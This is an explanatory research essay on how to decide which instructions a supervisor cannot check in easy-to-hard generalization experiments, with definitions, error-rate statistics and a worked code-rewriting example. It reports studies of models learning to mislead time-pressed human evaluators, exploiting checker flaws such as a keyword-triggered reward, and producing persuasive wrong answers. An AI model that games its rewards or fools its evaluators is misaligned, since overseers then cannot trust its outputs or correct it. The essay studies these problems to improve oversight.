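# How to decide which instructions a supervisor cannot check in easy-to-hard experiments

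## Easy-to-hard splits and what it means that a supervisor cannot check an item

Developers turn a language model into a useful assistant partly by training it on judgments of its responses. The model writes responses to an instruction, someone marks them as good or bad, and training makes responses like the good ones more likely. In the most common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of responses and a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the assistant on the predicted ratings, because paying people to rate every response would cost too much. The *supervisor* is the person, group or model whose judgments supply the training signal.

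All of this depends on the verdicts being right. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call RLHF very effective where raters can tell good behavior from bad, but they also describe an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether that code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Wen, Ankner and colleagues warn in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that training on such ratings may produce a model that tells people what they want to hear, or one whose behavior looks good on the surface but differs a lot from what anyone intended.

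Suppose training could leave the model following either of two rules: do what the user asked, or do whatever the supervisor will approve. As long as the supervisor judges every response correctly, the two rules earn the same reward, because a response wins approval if and only if it does what the user asked. The reward therefore doesn't favor either rule, though training may still lean toward one for other reasons, such as its being easier to learn. The rules earn different rewards only where the supervisor makes mistakes, for example by giving full reward to a wrong response that looks right.

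Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, have a notation for this. R\* is the reward that developers would like to give, such as 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. R^human is the verdict of an individual rater working under a time limit. R^train is the cheap automatic imitation of that verdict which the model actually trains against. Where the supervisor judges correctly, R^human equals R\*. (R^train may still go wrong by itself, and how reward models fare on instructions is a separate matter.)

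So a cautious developer might train a model only on instructions where the supervisor's verdicts are reliable, and hope that it still does what users ask on other instructions. Researchers test whether this works with an *easy-to-hard split*, which divides a dataset into an easy part for training and a hard part for testing. *Easy-to-hard generalization* is how well a model trained only on the easy part performs on the hard part.

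In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. They provided solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5, to imitate problems beyond human supervision. Their larger model, fine-tuned on the easy part alone, solved 32.2% of 500 test problems drawn from all five levels, compared with 35.4% for the same model fine-tuned on all the data. They also trained reward models on the easy part and used them to choose among many candidate solutions, which raised the larger model's score to 52.5%. These results are encouraging, but *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that such transfer is limited and shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows.

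MATH's levels describe how hard a problem is to solve, which may differ from how hard its answer is to check. Someone with the answer key can mark the final answer to a level 5 problem about as quickly as the final answer to a level 1 problem, while someone without the key may get lost in a long derivation at level 2. The levels alone therefore don't show whether a split by level matches what a particular supervisor can judge.

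### Grading what the supervisor cannot grade

The experiment a developer would most like to run tests whether the model still does what users ask when the supervisor cannot judge its responses. But someone has to grade those responses, and by hypothesis the supervisor can't do it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe the problem for AI agents that do AI safety research. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear evaluation criteria that experts reliably agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria. Fuzziness alone does little harm, because people can recognize a bus in a photograph without being able to specify what makes the answer right. They worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed.

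One response is to train the agent on a related task that people can supervise. In the paper's example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model behaves honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the outcomes of existing honesty evaluations. An agent that gets good at the proxy may have learned what drives model behavior, which might help it design better experiments, or it may have learned the quirks of existing evaluations. Its improvement on the proxy does not show which, because, in the paper's words, "you cannot directly measure generalisation if you cannot evaluate performance on the true task."

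Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could understand generalization well enough to predict it, so that nobody needs to grade the true task. Or they could get better at grading the true task, for example by breaking it into smaller pieces that people can judge. Developers cannot yet get the answer directly from either approach.

In the meantime, experimenters use *known-answer items*, whose correct verdicts they know independently of the supervisor. They also use a *stand-in supervisor*, a deliberately limited judge that can judge some of these items but fails on others. The model trains on the items the stand-in can judge, and the experimenters use the known answers to grade the model on the items where the stand-in fails.

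Stand-ins come in several kinds. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that a domain expert can judge and a non-expert can't, where the expert supplies the correct verdicts. They also suggest completed research problems whose results appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, so that the answer exists but the model has not read it. An experimenter can also put competent people under time pressure. Burns and colleagues used a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

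However, every such experiment measures what happens beyond the *stand-in's* limits, and its relevance to a real supervisor rests on an analogy. Burns and colleagues give two ways their analogy could fail. Weak models may make different kinds of errors from those people will make when judging systems more capable than themselves. The strong model's training text also contains a great deal of human-level work, which may make human-level performance artificially easy to elicit. The second problem applies equally to a non-expert stand-in checked by an expert, because the training text also contains much of what experts know. It applies less to research results newer than the model, which is a good reason to prefer them where there are enough.

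Sun and colleagues took an even simpler approach, withholding the solutions to levels 4 and 5 and treating those problems as if no supervisor could judge them. The experiment has known answers but no judge of limited ability, so the difficulty labels alone determine which problems count as uncheckable.

### A definition of checkability

Whether an instruction can be checked depends on who judges it and how, as well as on the instruction itself. An expert may be able to judge an instruction that a novice can't. A usable definition of checkability therefore has to name the parts of the judging arrangement.

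An *item* is one instruction together with the candidate responses that somebody has to judge. Let S be the supervisor. Let t be the *verification budget*, meaning the time, tools and reference material that S may use on the item. Let e be the *error tolerance*, the highest rate of wrong verdicts that the experimenter will accept. And let D be the source of the responses, usually a particular model at a particular stage of training. Then the item is *checkable* by S with budget t at tolerance e, for responses from D, if

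Pr(S's verdict on r, reached within t, is correct) ≥ 1 − e, for a response r drawn from D.

S is correct when it approves a response that does what the instruction asked or rejects one that doesn't. An experimenter can measure the probability that S is correct only on known-answer items.

The tolerance should be well below one half, because a coin flip gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it can do better than the coin. If 90% of the source's responses are good, this supervisor is wrong only 10% of the time. Experiments should therefore track *false acceptances*, verdicts that approve a response that does not do what the instruction asked.

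Changing any one of S, t, e and D can change whether an item counts as one the supervisor cannot check. The human study by Wen and colleagues helps illustrate this because it had correct verdicts for every item and used real people as judges under time limits. In one half of the study, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see a model's choice and its argument. In the other half, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a programming problem. They could write test cases and run the code. The error rates are averages over 250 sampled questions per task, so applying them to a single item wrongly assumes that every item is typical.

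The students, who all had experience with Python, misjudged 31.3% of the programs that came from the model before RLHF. People who have never written code would presumably have an error rate closer to the 50% expected from guessing if they had the same ten minutes to judge the same programs. The study did not test this, but the expert-and-novice experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose depend on such gaps between experts and novices.

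The budget matters as much. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, roughly several thousand words, and three to five people without time limits had settled the correct answers between them. With three minutes, individual evaluators got more than 40% of the verdicts wrong even before RLHF had changed the model. That is not far from guessing, on questions that people with more time could answer. (The comparison flatters the untimed readers a little, since their own votes define what counts as correct.)

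A supervisor's budget also includes tools. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes a system for the programming language Rust that moves part of a function into a helper function and then generates a formal proof that the new code is equivalent to the old. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified such proofs for short functions from real projects in roughly a second or less once the translation was complete. A supervisor who would have spent an afternoon on whether the two versions are equivalent and still been unsure can now settle it almost at once. This result covers only small functions and one kind of edit, and is little evidence about code in general, but the tool made those items checkable without any change to the code or the supervisor.

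The experimenter chooses the tolerance. At an error rate of 31.3%, the typical program in the study is checkable if the experimenter tolerates one wrong verdict in three and uncheckable if the experimenter tolerates only one in four, even though the students and programs are the same. Readers therefore need to know the tolerance when a paper calls its training items "checkable".

When deciding whether a supervisor can check an item, people most easily forget to consider where the responses came from. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests. Students from the same pool, given the same ten minutes, misjudged 31.3% of its programs before this training and 45.7% after. If we tolerate an error rate of up to 40%, the typical item went from checkable to uncheckable. The model had hardly improved at the task, but its wrong programs were now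 more likely to pass the evaluators' tests, harder to read, and less likely to contain the common mistakes that people look for. The evaluators' habits explain part of this. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs.

A re-examination of this study's code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training setup cut the story passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model lacked the information to answer correctly, and that the reward model never saw the story. When the critics fixed these faults and used a newer model, training in one of the question-answering settings raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behavior did not appear. On the programming task they found milder truncation, which may have pushed the model toward dense code, but they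 did not rerun that training. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces responses that fool people. But the point about D requires only that the same judges, with the same budget, make errors at different rates on responses from two sources, and the critics neither repeated nor disputed the human measurements.

A list of checkable instructions can therefore become outdated. Suppose an experimenter measures the supervisor's error rate on responses from the untrained model, labels the low-error items "easy", and trains the model on them. The trained model is a new source of responses, so the earlier error rates may no longer apply. Bowkis and colleagues describe how optimization for human approval tends to concentrate the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. To keep calling the easy items checkable, the experimenter has to measure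 the supervisor's error rate again on responses from the trained model.

### Checking and solving

Whether a supervisor can check a response is a separate question from whether the supervisor could have produced one. Sun and colleagues base their method on the observation that evaluation is easier than generation. This is often true. For example, multiplying two large numbers to confirm a factorization is easy, while finding the factors may be infeasible. But checking can also be harder than producing. Anyone can produce a function that behaves exactly like a given one by copying it, yet even an expert may be unable to tell whether someone else's rewrite behaves the same. Multiple-choice questions hide the distinction, because judging whether the model picked the right one of two options amounts to answering the question, except that the supervisor may have an argument to read. Most easy-to-hard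 evidence comes from question answering, where it is natural to assume that people who get a question wrong cannot judge an answer to it. For an instruction such as "rewrite this function" or "summarize this contract", whether people can write a good response does not establish whether they can judge one.

### Instructions that a supervisor can check in part

Questions with one right answer are also easier to classify than instructions, because each has only one thing to get right. An ordinary instruction combines several requirements, and a supervisor may be able to check some of them but not others.

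Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, gave six models a prompt of this kind. (Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does.) The prompt told the model to make a Python program run faster, output only valid Python, leave out explanations and comments, and return the program unchanged if it could not optimize it safely. A supervisor with a computer can check in seconds whether the output is valid Python and whether it contains comments. Speed is easy to measure on the inputs the supervisor times, but less certain on others. Safety, meaning that the faster program still does what the old one did, is much harder to check. The instruction to return the program unchanged may be the hardest, because the supervisor can confidently approve an unchanged program only by knowing that the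 model could not have optimized it safely.

Suppose the supervisor judges each requirement separately and approves the response only if every requirement passes. The overall verdict can be wrong only if at least one of the separate verdicts is wrong, so the overall error rate is at most the sum of the separate error rates. With three requirements at 1% error and one at 25%, the overall rate is at most 28%, and nearly all of that comes from the one hard requirement. Even perfect checks on the three easy requirements would lower this limit by only 3 percentage points.

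Judging a response can also take far less work than checking every requirement separately. If a response breaks a requirement the supervisor can check, the supervisor can correctly reject it without checking the hard part. For example, a model that keeps adding chatty explanations when the instruction forbids them produces responses that are easy to judge. Once training removes that habit, the remaining responses can fail only on the part the supervisor cannot check, so the same instruction becomes less checkable as the model gets better at following the rest of it.

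An instruction with three easy requirements and one hard one is difficult to place in an easy-to-hard split. Labeling it "easy" trains the model on verdicts that are unreliable about the hard requirement, where the rule "do what the supervisor will approve" can outscore the rule "do what the user asked". Labeling it "hard" discards three good training signals. Experimenters can avoid this choice by recording a verdict for each requirement, provided the requirements can be judged separately. The speed and safety of an optimization are hard to judge separately, since the easiest way to make a program faster is to let it do less.

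### An example: rewriting a function

Take the instruction "rewrite this function so that it gives the same output for every input", and apply it to a small piece of Python:

```python
def peak(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The user supplies three tests. The list [3, 1, 2] should give 3, [5] should give 5, and [0, 7, 7] should give 7. Here are four possible responses from a model.

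| Response | The three supplied tests | Same return value on every list of whole numbers | Leaves the caller's list as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return max(xs)` | pass | no: [-3, -1] gives -1 where the original gives 0, and an empty list causes an error | yes |
| `xs.sort()`, then `return max([0, *xs[-1:]])` | pass | yes | no: it sorts the list |
| `return max([0, *xs])` | pass | yes | yes |
| the original function, unchanged | pass | yes | yes |

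A supervisor who runs the tests can be certain about the first column of results. If the reward depends on that column, all four responses earn the same reward, so training does not favor the third.

Running two functions cannot show that they agree on every input, because there are infinitely many lists. One mismatch proves that the functions differ, but matches prove only that they agree on the inputs tested. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that reviewers treat a passed test as evidence about the tested behavior and not call it equivalence. A careful reader can establish equivalence by reasoning for six lines of code, but probably not for six hundred, at least within any budget that a training run would allow. The task is still crisp in the sense of Bowkis and colleagues, since two functions either agree everywhere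 or don't, and experts would not dispute what that means. An item can therefore have a definite correct verdict and still be uncheckable.

Dristi and Dwyer measured how often tests miss a real difference between a program and its rewrite. They collected 4,368 rewrites, some from the prompt about speed and some from a similar prompt about simplification, and kept the 3,538 that compiled and finished in time. They compared each rewrite with its original on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs, a technique called differential fuzzing. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different output on at least one input. There were 933 such rewrites in total, and 202 of them (about 22%) passed every test that came with the dataset. More tests did not obviously help. The share missed was slightly larger in the dataset with about 21 tests per problem than in the one with three,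 possibly because many of the larger dataset's tests exercised the same paths through the code.

A supervisor who approves exactly those rewrites that pass the supplied tests would have been wrong on 202 of 3,538 rewrites, just under 6%. At a tolerance of 10%, the requirement "same output for every input" therefore counts as checkable under the definition, using only the supplied tests. But the same supervisor approves more than a fifth of the broken rewrites, and training on these verdicts would reward them. The true figure may also be somewhat worse, since fuzzing tries only a finite set of inputs and can miss differences too. The six models are old by now, and a newer model would likely break fewer functions, but there is no particular reason to expect that the tests would catch a larger share of those it still broke.

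So far, "what the user asked" has meant the literal words. But the literal and intended readings of this instruction differ in at least three places, and all four responses in the table pass the supplied tests regardless.

The literal wording is too weak in one respect. "Same output" naturally means the same return value, and the response that sorts the caller's list meets that requirement for every list of whole numbers. But hardly any programmer would accept that rewrite if other code relies on the list's order. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) uses a notion of preserved behavior that is closer to what people mean, covering return values, whether a call throws an exception, which method the program ends up invoking, and whether the state visible from outside stays the same. A supervisor who compares only return values is therefore checking the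 literal instruction but missing part of the intended one.

A supervisor also has to check that the code has changed in the way the user wanted, because an unchanged function gives the same output as the original for every input but does nothing for the user. This check takes only a glance for `peak`, but for a request like "make this module easier to maintain" it takes judgment, and competent reviewers may disagree.

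Finally, "every input" includes inputs on which the original is wrong. A function called `peak` that returns 0 for [-3, -1] looks like it has a bug, but the instruction, read literally, requires the rewrite to preserve that result. The user may well want this if other code depends on the 0, or may want the bug fixed. Until somebody asks the user, there is no settled correct verdict for the supervisor to reach, even with more time or better tools.

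All of this now happens at the scale that Burns and colleagues imagined in 2023. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not disinterested.) The original had 535,496 lines, and the change added more than a million. He wanted the new Bun to keep the architecture, performance and features of the old one. Nobody was going to review a million lines by hand, so he relied on an existing test suite with about a million assertions and on separate instances of Claude that saw only the changes and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One of these instances caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same piece of memory twice.

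Sumner's intended instruction, though, was closer to "keep everything except the bugs" than to "keep everything". He undertook the rewrite because the old version kept crashing and leaking memory, and a port that was faithful on every input would have crashed wherever the original did. If no test triggers a particular crash, a port that reproduces it and one that removes it get the same test results.

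## Supervisor error rate as the dividing line

The definition of checkability gives a rule for splitting a dataset. Experimenters collect items with known answers, have the supervisor judge the responses within the budget, and call an item uncheckable if the share of wrong verdicts exceeds the tolerance. This share is the quantity that matters for training, whereas verdict time and disagreement among judges are at best correlated with it. The rule is harder to apply than it sounds because a single error rate mixes two kinds of mistake and each item needs many verdicts.

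### False acceptances and false rejections

A supervisor can approve a bad response or reject a good one. Let a be the false acceptance rate, the share of bad responses that the supervisor approves. Let b be the false rejection rate, the share of good responses that the supervisor rejects. If a share g of all responses are good, then

overall error rate = (1 − g) × a + g × b.

The overall rate therefore depends on both how good the model is and how well the supervisor judges. *EduPanel* (2026) gives some realistic values for a and b. Researchers planted errors in some of an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, and experts then checked the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so a was 56% and b was 10%.

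If half of the ratings were wrong, these experts would have an overall error rate of 33%. If only one rating in ten were wrong, their error rate would drop to 14.6%, even though they were no better at checking. The supervisor who approves everything unread would then have an error rate of 10%, so a 10% limit on the overall error rate would admit that supervisor and exclude the experts.

The two mistakes also affect training differently. When the supervisor rejects a good response, the model learns more slowly, but it will usually be rewarded for some other good response. When the supervisor approves a bad response, training makes similar responses more likely. If the supervisor repeats the mistake, training reinforces those responses further, and they can replace the good ones.

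This runaway happens only if the model can provoke the same mistake repeatedly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in place of human raters, and concludes that whether the model can provoke a mistake repeatedly matters more than how often the checker errs. In one experiment it covers, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions at random, and the model still scored 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded responses that contained the word "python", and the model solved 0.6% of arithmetic problems on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

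Even when mistakes are random, false acceptances seem to do somewhat more harm than false rejections. In two runs of a code generation experiment, a and b added up to 0.7. The model scored 16.0 when most of the mistakes were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the checker made no mistakes. False rejections also do harm, because the model learns to do what the supervisor approves. One model learned to answer in Chinese because its checker was rejecting correct answers in English.

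How far this carries over to human supervisors is uncertain. All of these rewards were automatic, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. People's mistakes are less regular than a keyword rule's. But the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues kept writing a few simple tests per program, which a model can learn to pass.

The rule should therefore have two tolerances, perhaps 5% for false acceptances and 20% for false rejections. To apply it, the experimenter needs both good and bad responses to every item. The experimenter also has to fix how strict the supervisor should be, because being stricter makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tried twelve prompts on one model that was checking proofs. The stricter prompts made it miss fewer errors but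 reject more correct proofs. A human supervisor told to "reject if in doubt" would presumably change in the same way, so the description of the split should include what the supervisor was told.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

An error rate also hides how many of the correct verdicts were luck. Suppose a supervisor knows the right verdict on a share k of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. Then the supervisor is right on k + (1 − k)/2 of them, which rearranges to

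k = 1 − 2 × error rate.

To meet a tolerance of 10%, the supervisor must therefore actually know the verdict on 80% of the items, but a tolerance of 25% requires only 50%. The correction makes the human results of Wen and colleagues look considerably worse. For the question-answering half of the study, they used two reward models, one built from ratings of this task and one from general user preferences.

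| Setting | Error rate before and after training | k before and after | False acceptance rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 14%, −17% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 18%, 4% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 37%, 9% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

A share cannot be negative, so the −17% means that the coin-tossing story is wrong in that case. These evaluators were not guessing. The responses led them to the wrong answer, and a coin would have served them better. (The correction is approximate here, since evaluators could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as disagreeing with the model. They computed false acceptances only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the comparison would be fair.)

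When a supervisor guesses with a bias, for example by approving most things, a better measure is Youden's index:

J = 1 − a − b.

J is 0 for a supervisor who approves everything (a = 1, b = 0) and for one who approves 70% of responses at random (a = 0.7, b = 0.3). It equals k for the fair coin-tosser above and 0.34 for the experts in *EduPanel*. Gupta and Joshi report an analysis in which, as long as mistakes are random, a model learns at a speed proportional to J, learns nothing at J = 0, and gets worse when J is negative. But J weights both kinds of mistake equally, so it can't replace a separate limit on false acceptances.

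### How many verdicts one item needs

So far the error rates have been averages over many items, but an easy-to-hard split needs a label for each one. Suppose ten people judge a response to one instruction and eight of them are right. Their success rate is 0.8, but another ten people might have done better or worse. The Wilson interval is a standard way of finding which underlying success rates are compatible with such a count. With p for the observed share, n for the number of verdicts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

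[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For eight out of ten, this gives a range of about 0.49 to 0.94, so people could be guessing on the item or could comfortably meet a threshold of 0.9.

Even ten correct verdicts out of ten can't show that an item is checkable, because the interval still reaches down to 0.72. An experimenter who wants the whole interval above 0.9 needs at least 35 verdicts, even if all of them are correct. Ten verdicts can show that an item is uncheckable if seven or fewer are correct, since even seven puts the top of the interval just below 0.9.

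If an experimenter ignored the interval and accepted every item with nine or ten correct verdicts, about 38% of items with a true success rate of only 0.8 would be accepted by chance, and about 26% of items with a true rate of exactly 0.9 would be rejected. The wrongly accepted items would add unreliable verdicts to the training set.

Collecting 35 verdicts per item takes a lot of time. At ten minutes per verdict, judging just one model's programs for Wen and colleagues' 250 programming questions would take nearly 1,500 hours, while their entire human study took about 150. The verdicts also have to come from different people, because someone who judges the same question twice may do better the second time. The measured error rate is therefore an average over a pool of people. If half of the pool always gets an item right and the other half always gets it wrong, the measured rate is 50%, although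 each person's own rate is either 0% or 100%.

### Pooling items into groups

The usual solution is to group similar items and measure one error rate for the whole group. With 40 items and ten verdicts on each, 320 correct verdicts out of 400 give an interval for accuracy of about 0.76 to 0.84, clearly below 0.9. This interval is somewhat too narrow, because verdicts on the same item tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 400 verdicts are about as informative as 108 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 0.71 to 0.86. That is still below 0.9, so the group can be classified.

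But the experimenter has now classified the group rather than each item in it. A group of 100 items with an average error rate of 10% might contain 90 items with an error rate of 2% and ten with an error rate of 82%. All 100 would count as checkable, even though the training signal would be wrong most of the time on ten of them.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives a real example in which the supervisor is an automatic verifier. The verifier had accepted 14,274 claims about European heart-disease guidelines. An expert reviewed 100 of them blind and found five wrong, including one that gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The sample combined claims that a second automatic judge had disputed, of which 27.3% were wrong, with randomly chosen claims, of which 2.2% were wrong. Weighting each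 group by how common it is gives an estimated error rate of 3.2% for all accepted claims, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Disputed claims therefore made up only about 4% of the total, so a single pooled rate would have almost completely hidden their higher error rate.

(The 3.2% is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate. If a model makes few mistakes, few accepted claims will be wrong even when the verifier accepts everything. To find the false acceptance rate, one would also have to count the wrong claims that the verifier rejected.)

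A compromise is to adjust the group's average using each item's own verdicts. If the group average is 0.9 and the experimenter gives it the weight of 20 verdicts, an item with eight correct out of ten gets an estimate of (18 + 8)/30, or about 0.87. This keeps some of the differences between items, but with so few verdicts the estimate still depends mostly on the group average.

The choice of groups therefore matters. If the experimenter groups items by topic, every item in a topic gets nearly the same label, so the result is a split by topic even though it is based on error rates. Grouping by length or format causes the same problem.

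### What human supervisors get wrong

A suitable source of known-answer items is GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Domain experts wrote the questions, which are "Google-proof", meaning that a web search doesn't give the answer away. An experimenter can therefore use a non-expert as the stand-in supervisor and the experts' answers as the key. However, how often a non-expert answers such a question correctly is a measure of solving. A supervisor sees a response, perhaps with a derivation, which may help a non-expert recognize the right answer or may sell them a wrong one. (With four options to choose from, the correction for guessing changes too. Chance accuracy is 25%, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75.)

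Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measured how people judge model responses in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They used five kinds of task: sums, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, science questions (GPQA combined with 1,000 basic science questions), and "transforms". A transform is an instruction to rework some information, such as shortening every keynote in a conference agenda by 15 minutes and shifting the rest of the schedule. In a first study, they asked people how likely a person would be to fail at each task, and used the replies to put all five kinds on a common difficulty scale from 0 to 100. In a second study, participants marked each model response as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure.

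Easy items are not always checkable. Zhou and colleagues found that false acceptances were rare only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. An anagram can be very hard to solve and still take a few seconds to check. For cities, science and transforms, they found no range of difficulty in which people's false acceptances were rare enough to call safe. People could tell that a question was difficult but still accepted wrong answers to it, and they did not reject more answers as the questions got harder. The news site Futurism puts the participants' misjudgments at between 10% and 40%.

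This is a serious problem for anyone who sorts items by how hard they look and calls the easy ones checkable. The transforms are the most relevant part because they are ordinary instructions with a definite correct result. The study is limited in that most participants were not experts, and they judged models released between 2020 and 2023. A domain expert would surely do better on the science questions, but it's less clear that one would do much better on a conference agenda, which mainly requires patience.

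Wen and colleagues chose their evaluators more carefully. They hired 45 people for the reading questions and 20 for the programs, gave them practice items, and kept 35 and 10, dropping those who blindly agreed with the model or were careless. The remaining evaluators kept up their effort when the judging got harder. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but 90% of the programming evaluators still had a higher error rate on the trained model's programs. Critics have good reasons to doubt that normal training would produce such misleading responses, but the people who made these errors were screened, paid and motivated.

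More recent measurements don't suggest that people have become good at this. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about digital logic circuits. On the seven questions where no model matched the official solution, students labeled an incorrect answer as correct in 68% of their judgments. They were picking which model was right, which may have nudged them toward naming one, so the rate would probably have been lower if they had judged each answer alone.

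The experts in *EduPanel* did better but still missed more than half of the planted errors. They caught 29% of errors that shifted a rating by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four, so a single false acceptance rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

These studies cover a few narrow areas, and none measures expert error on a broad set of instructions given to a current model. They support the modest conclusion that experimenters have to measure error rates and cannot assume they are low just because the items seem easy or the judges seem qualified.

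### When nobody has the correct verdict

The rule cannot be applied to instructions that nobody can check, because measuring a supervisor's error rate requires knowing the correct verdicts. A developer whose supervisor is at the limit of human ability therefore has to rely on measures that work without an answer key. Experimenters can instead use a stand-in supervisor and items with known answers, but that biases the choice of items.

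Questions with known answers are a biased sample, because they are the ones somebody managed to settle. *UQ* (2025) shows how many questions such a sample can leave out. Its researchers gave models questions with no known answers and ran the responses through an automatic validator, which passed responses to 144 questions. They then asked domain experts, or the people who had posed the questions, for verdicts, but could get them on only 91. Most of the models' solutions were wrong.

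Suppose we had measured some supervisor's error rate on those 91 questions and found 10%. The error rate over all 144 could then be anywhere from about 6%, if the supervisor were right on all of the other 53, to about 43%, if it were wrong on all of them. The overall rate is probably above 10%, since questions that experts couldn't settle are likely to be hard for the supervisor too. Instructions with known answers probably also tend to be those with short, definite results, because these are the easiest to put in an answer key. A set of such instructions will contain many requests to sort a list and few to make a module easier to maintain.

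Even the key can be wrong. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, well-trained students labeled what people meant by their text messages, and a domain expert later reviewed the messages on which a model disagreed with them. In the evaluation set, the model and the students disagreed on 15% of messages, and the students' label was wrong in 53% of those cases. At least 8% of the labels were therefore wrong, and a perfect supervisor scored against them would have appeared to make 8% errors. With a tolerance of 10%, that leaves almost no room for real ones. (The set was a selection from a larger collection, so 8% need not hold for the whole.)

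Planting errors only partly avoids this problem. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that models had written from source passages, after the researchers had planted a false claim for the models to pick up. If a judge objected to an answer that had avoided the planted claim, the researchers counted a false alarm. People reviewed 25 of these false alarms and found none that was clearly a mistake by the judge. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, real error. The answer key covered only the planted claim, so an answer without that claim could still be wrong elsewhere. The same thing could easily happen with a rewritten function, where the experimenter knows about the bug they inserted but not about the one the model added.

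The practical remedy is to have an expert recheck every case where the supervisor and the answer key disagree, plus a random sample of the cases where they agree. Reviewing only the disagreements misses the mistakes the supervisor and the key share, which makes the supervisor look more accurate than they are.

### When wrong responses are persuasive

A supervisor's error rate also depends on how convincing the wrong responses are, as the programming evaluators' results before and after training showed. One could therefore reasonably ask whether the rule measures anything about the instruction.

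The effect also appears in other studies. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants with a financial stake in judging AI answers correctly accepted more answers as correct when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. With the explanations, a large share of the accepted answers were wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic verifier without access to a reference answer that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's.

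Part of the reply is that the definition already names the source of the responses, D, so error must be measured again after training. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring both kinds of error on the trained model's own responses at the start and end of training. An item that met the tolerance only at the start should not count as checkable for that experiment.

That doesn't fully answer the objection, because an experimenter has to choose the training items before the trained model exists. One pessimistic option is to collect wrong responses to each item from several models, including ones trained to persuade, and use the highest false acceptance rate among them. With few verdicts per response, the highest rate will often be high by chance, so a second group of judges should measure it again. Planted errors are a poor substitute because the researcher who invents them will probably not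 think of mistakes unlike those humans make. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make such mistakes, for example by giving a test for scheming the file name "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

It also helps to distinguish a supervisor who is lenient in general from one who is fooled by a particular source. *Verification Mirage* (2026) does this for AI models that check answers to questions about medical images. It uses only wrong answers, so every acceptance is an error, and fits a statistical model with separate terms for how lenient each verifier is, how persuasive each answering model is, and whether the two are the same model. The last term shows whether a verifier is especially likely to accept its own mistakes. With human supervisors, an experimenter could fit a similar model with terms for the item, the judge and the source. If a new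 source raises the error rate by a similar amount on all items, the items keep their order and only the cut-off needs to move, but if it raises the rate on only some items, the old ranking is of little use.

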